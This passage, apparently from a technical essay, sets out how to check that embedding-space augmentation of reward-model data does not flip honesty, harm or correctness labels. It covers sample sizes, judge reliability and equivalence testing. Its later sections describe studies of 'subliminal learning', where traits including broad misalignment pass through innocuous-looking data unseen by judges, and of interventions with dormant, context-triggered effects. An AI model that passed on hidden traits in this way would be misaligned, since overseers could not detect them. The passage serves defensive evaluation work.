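4. Do the same with vectors left where they were, and with vectors moved equally far in random directions.
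5. Show judges each new text beside its original, along with the prompt, in random order and without revealing which is which. Ask about one attribute at a time.
6. Mix in pairs with a known answer. Some contain a planted flip, such as a deleted "probably", and others differ only in wording.
7. If the flip rates are low enough, train a model on the augmented data and test it on new pairs in which a small edit should change the verdict.

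The comparisons in step 4 help locate the source of errors. If judges find 4 flips among 300 unmoved vectors, 5 among 300 random moves and 15 among 300 tone moves, decoding probably causes about 4 of the 15 and the tone direction about 10. A better decoder would remove the decoding errors, but a smaller step would not.

In step 5, the judge assesses each attribute separately because a judge asked only whether two answers mean the same thing may overlook a lost hedge. The judge compares the texts side by side because separate ratings are noisy. A judge who rates each text alone and errs 10% of the time will give different verdicts on 18% of pairs in which nothing has changed (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), which would hide a real flip rate of 1%.

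Step 3 is hardest for methods like LENS, where the developer would also have to train a text decoder. A fluent decoder might put back a missing "probably" because such sentences usually contain one. The text would then pass the check even though the reward model trains on a vector that has lost the hedge.

### How many checks are enough

If the flip rate is p, the chance of finding no flips in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the developer finds no flips in 300 checks, they can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about 1%. With no flips in 3,000 checks, that limit falls to about 0.1%. A flip rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 wrong labels in a dataset of 100,000 altered answers. If the developer finds 3 flips in 300 checks, the limit rises to 2.6%.

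The checks must be independent. If a developer makes ten noisy copies of each of 30 answers, and the copies of an answer tend to flip together, the 300 checks provide little more information than 30 would, and the limit is close to 10%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faces a similar problem when comparing scientists' reviews, because many pairs of comments concern the same paper. The researchers resampled whole papers instead of single pairs to avoid understating the margin of error.

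Testing several properties at once also weakens the result. To be 95% confident about honesty, harmfulness and correctness together, the developer needs about 98.3% confidence in each, which raises the upper limit on each flip rate from 1% to 1.4%. Trying many moves and keeping one that passes is riskier. A move with a true flip rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 checks without a flip. If a developer tries 20 such moves, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, so a move chosen this way needs to be tested again on a fresh sample.

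Judges miss some flips. If they catch 80%, they see flips at a rate of 0.8p, and 300 clean checks limit the true rate to about 1.25%. The 80% is estimated from the planted flips in step 6 and has a margin of error. A judge who catches 20 of 25 planted flips might catch only about 62% in the long run, which would raise the limit to 1.6%. Real flips may also be harder to spot than planted ones. Without an estimate of how many flips judges catch, a clean result is very weak evidence that the true rate is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judge models that check automated customer transactions, concludes that a judge's reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless there is independent human data.

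False alarms matter too, because real flips are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 altered answers have flipped, and that the judge catches 8 of them but also flags 3% of the unchanged answers. The judge then flags about 38 answers, of which 30 are false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

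where sensitivity is the share of real flips that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of unchanged answers that the judge passes. With 5% flagged, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, the estimate is 0.02/0.77, or 2.6%. If the specificity is really 95%, the estimate is zero. The correction is therefore fragile when flips are rare, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then small. It is usually better to have a careful person recheck every flagged pair. There are few of them, and this removes most of the false alarms, though it can't recover the flips that the judge missed.

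### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A developer who instead compares average honesty scores before and after the move, and finds no significant difference, has not shown that honesty is unchanged. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains that a study can find no clear evidence of a difference either because there is none or because the study was too small to detect one.

The same mistake is easy to make with flips. If judges find 6 flips in 300 tone moves and 2 in 300 random moves, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.29, far from significant. But the tone move flipped three times as many labels, and the sample is too small to conclude that it is as safe as random noise.

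In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the move changes the label enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a common version, the two one-sided tests procedure. The developer first chooses the smallest change that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a change that large in either direction. If that threshold is 0.05 in average honesty, and the measured change is −0.03 with a standard error of 0.03, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.02. The change is not statistically significant, but the move fails the equivalence test because the interval includes drops larger than 0.05. With a change of −0.01 and a standard error of 0.01, the interval runs from about −0.026 to 0.006, and the move passes because the whole interval is within 0.05 of zero.

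The developer has to set the limit before seeing the data, because afterward they can always choose one that the move satisfies. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) lists other options, including Bayesian methods and reading the confidence interval directly. No test of average honesty can replace counting the flips, because flips in opposite directions cancel in an average.

### Rare flips that do great damage

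A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose that 1% of a dataset's answers give a drug dose, and that the move corrupts the dose in a fifth of them. The overall flip rate is only 0.2%, so 300 random checks have a 55% chance of finding no corrupted doses. A model trained on the augmented data would still learn from dosage answers of which a fifth are wrong, possibly dangerously.

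The remedy is to sample dosage answers separately. In a sample of 300, the judges should see about 60 corrupted doses. The same applies to other kinds of text where a small change does serious harm, such as warnings about drug interactions, answers to people in a crisis and instructions for handling chemicals. The developer has to think of these categories beforehand, so a random sample is still necessary to catch problems nobody thought of.

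Setting a different limit on the flip rate for each category also helps. A rate of 1% might be tolerable for slightly overconfident film recommendations. For doses, even 3,000 checks with no flips may not be enough, and a program that compares every number before and after the move would take less work and be more reliable.

### Who can judge

The best judge of correctness is often a program or a specialist, such as a pharmacist who can spot a wrong dose that most readers would accept. Judges may not be able to tell from a text alone whether it is honest, but for a tone move they need only check that both versions make the same claims with the same hedges.

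Testing three attributes on 3,000 pairs takes 9,000 judgements, so most developers will want language models to do at least some of the judging. How well models judge honesty depends on the model and the task. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), GPT-4o and one human annotator labelled 50 answers as truthful or deceptive and agreed on 86% of them. With so few answers, the 95% interval runs from 76% to 94%. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared a judge model with the majority verdict of human annotators. The model labelled as deceptive 88.9% of the answers that the annotators considered deceptive, and the annotators agreed with 94.4% of its deceptive labels. These figures exclude answers that people marked as unclear, where many flips may occur.

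The same study points out that agreement between judges does not show that they are accurate. Its two strongest independent judges agreed well with each other, but no ground truth existed for the answers. This limit applies to any panel of models, because they can all make the same mistake, such as overlooking a missing "probably".

One solution is to test a model against human labels before using it as a judge. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) had two people label 60 conversations without seeing any model's verdicts. To qualify as a judge of lying, a model needed a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70 (a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and people could reject no more than 15% of the lies it reported. It had to meet both standards on two sets of 30 conversations, one of which the researchers labelled only after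 they had fixed the judge's instructions. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. A developer looking for flips would also want to require that the judge catch a minimum share of real flips, since missed flips weaken the bound.

Harm can be hard to judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models recognise explicit harm such as violence fairly well, but are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The same may well be true of medical advice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that harm judges lose accuracy on outputs unlike those their developers validated them on, including outputs from a different model. Text decoded from a moved vector is also likely to differ from the validation outputs, so people should label some of it in addition to the cleanly edited pairs from step 6.

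A judge model can also agree with people on averages but not on single answers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and judge models rated 300 responses for several traits. On single responses, their ratings correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, a trait close to sycophancy. The correlation was much higher when the researchers averaged the ratings of each model's responses. A judge like this might be able to rank models by deference, but it could not reliably detect whether one altered answer had become more deferential.

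Human verdicts can be wrong too. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had people and models decide whether sources supported a claim. Two people agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims, and the models agreed with one of them on 80.4% to 90.2% of a larger set. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that this person had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. For hedging, the stricter judge may be better, so it helps to check disagreements before counting them as the model's mistakes.

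### Judges that read the same vectors

When altered examples never become text, the obvious judge is another network that takes the vectors as input. The 93.9% figure for preserved preference order in LENS comes from such a judge. But if the encoder gives a hedged and an unhedged diagnosis the same vector, no judge with only that vector as input can distinguish them. More realistically, the two vectors differ slightly, and a judge trained on the same embeddings as the reward model tends to miss the same small differences that the reward model does.

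A classifier may miss relevant information that the vectors contain. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* trained small classifiers to distinguish original pairs from paraphrased pairs that had reversed a reward model's preference. On a set of human preferences about harmlessness, classifiers given the raw activations were right 51% to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Classifiers given sparse autoencoder features of the same activations were right 92% to 95% of the time.

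The study shows that a judge that reads raw activations can miss an important change that another way of reading them makes obvious. A judge that reads text and has no connection to the altered model avoids the shared weakness, though it may have others. The study looked only at cases where the preference had already reversed, so it does not show how common such reversals are. Its paraphrases kept the meaning, so it also does not show that sparse autoencoder features would reveal a loss of honesty.

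### Testing the trained model

Step 7 tests whether wrong labels that went undetected did any damage. The test needs both paraphrases that should not change a reward model's output and edits that should. A robust model can miss the edits that should change its output, as the digit models did.

For the second kind, the developer makes small edits with a known effect to new answers not used in the augmentation. Deleting "probably" from the headache diagnosis should lower its score, and so should changing 500 mg to 5,000 mg. The set should also include cases where the same edit has the opposite effect, such as deleting "probably" from "Paris is probably the capital of France". Otherwise, a model could pass by rewarding hedges.

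The result is most informative when compared with that of the same model trained without augmentation. If the model ranks 270 of 300 such pairs correctly without augmentation and only 240 with it, augmentation has made the model less sensitive to the differences that matter, even if its benchmark score has risen. The developer should report honesty, harmfulness and correctness separately, because in a combined score a gain on pairs that differ in a dose could hide a loss on pairs that differ in a hedge.

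### What output checks miss

A moved vector can produce a good answer and still be unlike any vector the model normally uses. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with the results of several common interventions, including adding a difference of means and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. All of the interventions produced divergent representations, meaning vectors that depart from the natural distribution.

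Some divergence is harmless, such as a change in the null space of the later layers. A less obvious case involves two properties that normally vary together. Suppose that a network's reading of confidence is usually 3 for long answers and 1 for short ones, but that later layers use only its sign. Putting a reading of 1 into a long answer creates a combination that never occurs naturally, yet the output stays the same because 1 and 3 are both positive. A developer who rejected every unnatural vector would reject this one for no good reason. (As before, this covers only the model's own output, not a reward model trained on the vectors.)

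The harmful cases are harder to detect. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Natural members of A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one member of B changes the output to A, as intended, but does so by activating only the third unit. Someone who checked only the output would wrongly conclude that the move had given the example the normal properties of A.

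Such a route can change the output when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the third unit and a signal from the context both contribute to a class C. The network still classifies the altered example as A while the signal is weak. Once the signal passes 0.75, it classifies the altered example as C, though it does not classify natural examples as C at that level. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. By analogy, a moved vector might produce a careful medical answer to every prompt in the test but a careless one when the user mentions being in a hurry.

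Finding all such changes would require testing every context, which is impossible. The researchers suggest checking for units that are active only after the intervention, pulling altered vectors back toward the natural region, and testing in varied contexts. They also trained an intervention to stay closer to natural vectors. On artificial data, this nearly halved a measure of divergence (from 0.043 to 0.024) while accuracy barely changed (0.981 to 0.977). But they have no reliable way to tell harmful divergence from harmless, so divergence gives a developer reason to look more closely but doesn't establish whether the label is wrong.

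### Traits that readers can't see in the data

Even if every altered answer is readable, natural and correctly labelled, the dataset as a whole can teach something that no single answer shows. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers. A judge who read the numbers would have found nothing to object to, but a "student" model trained on them came to prefer owls too. The version published in Nature in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, includes teachers with broadly misaligned behaviour.

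The effect also applies to data made by steering. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they steered teachers directly and trained students on the resulting numbers, the students learned the steering vector every time, even when it was random, but their behaviour visibly changed only when the vector was effective at steering. Their explanation is that steering also leaves traces specific to the model, which remain after filtering removes everything related to the trait. A student built on a different model usually can't pick up these traces, so training one on the data should reduce the risk.

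The effect's practical importance has been in dispute since June 2026, when Nief, Fu and colleagues tied it to one method of fine-tuning in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's weight matrices unchanged and adds a small correction to each. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. They found that the trait was passed on most strongly at middling ranks, less at very low or high ones, and not at all when they trained all the weights. How strongly the trait showed also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 0.9% with a different one.

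In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the peak at middling ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately, students with the lowest ranks picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that had trained all its weights. With 500,000 different sequences, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. This refutes the claim that the effect depends on LoRA, although LoRA makes it appear with much less data.

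The main concern for augmentation is the amount of data, since its purpose is to turn a small dataset into a large one. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times helped the higher ranks far less than adding new sequences did. None of these studies trained on moved vectors, so it is unclear whether slightly altered copies would count as new examples here.

Selecting data can be enough to introduce a bias. Feng and colleagues also tested a method that takes existing preference pairs and keeps those whose preferred response becomes relatively more likely when a model is told to love owls. The student can acquire the preference for owls even though no response or label is changed. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary note, reports a similar result without a biased teacher. Leaving chosen numbers out of random lists changed the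 animal that a model named as its favourite. So a filter that discards most generated pairs, like the one in CROME, could introduce a bias even if every remaining label is correct.

Steering a model away from a trait may not prevent the trait from passing to models trained on its output. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. Students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat as the animal they loved in 42% of answers, and students of the cat-hating teachers did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The pattern was different for crimson, as students of a teacher that hated the colour rarely chose it as their favourite. Most of this research concerns simple preferences like these, and it is much less clear how easily something as complex as dishonesty passes on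 in ordinary training data.

Judging more examples would not reveal a trait of this kind, so the developer has to train one model on the augmented data and another on the same number of ordinary examples, then test both for traits the move was not meant to affect. Feng and colleagues found that the same data could pass on almost nothing under one training set-up and a strong preference under another. The developer should therefore train both models with the rank, learning rate and amount of data planned for the final model, and test both with several system prompts.
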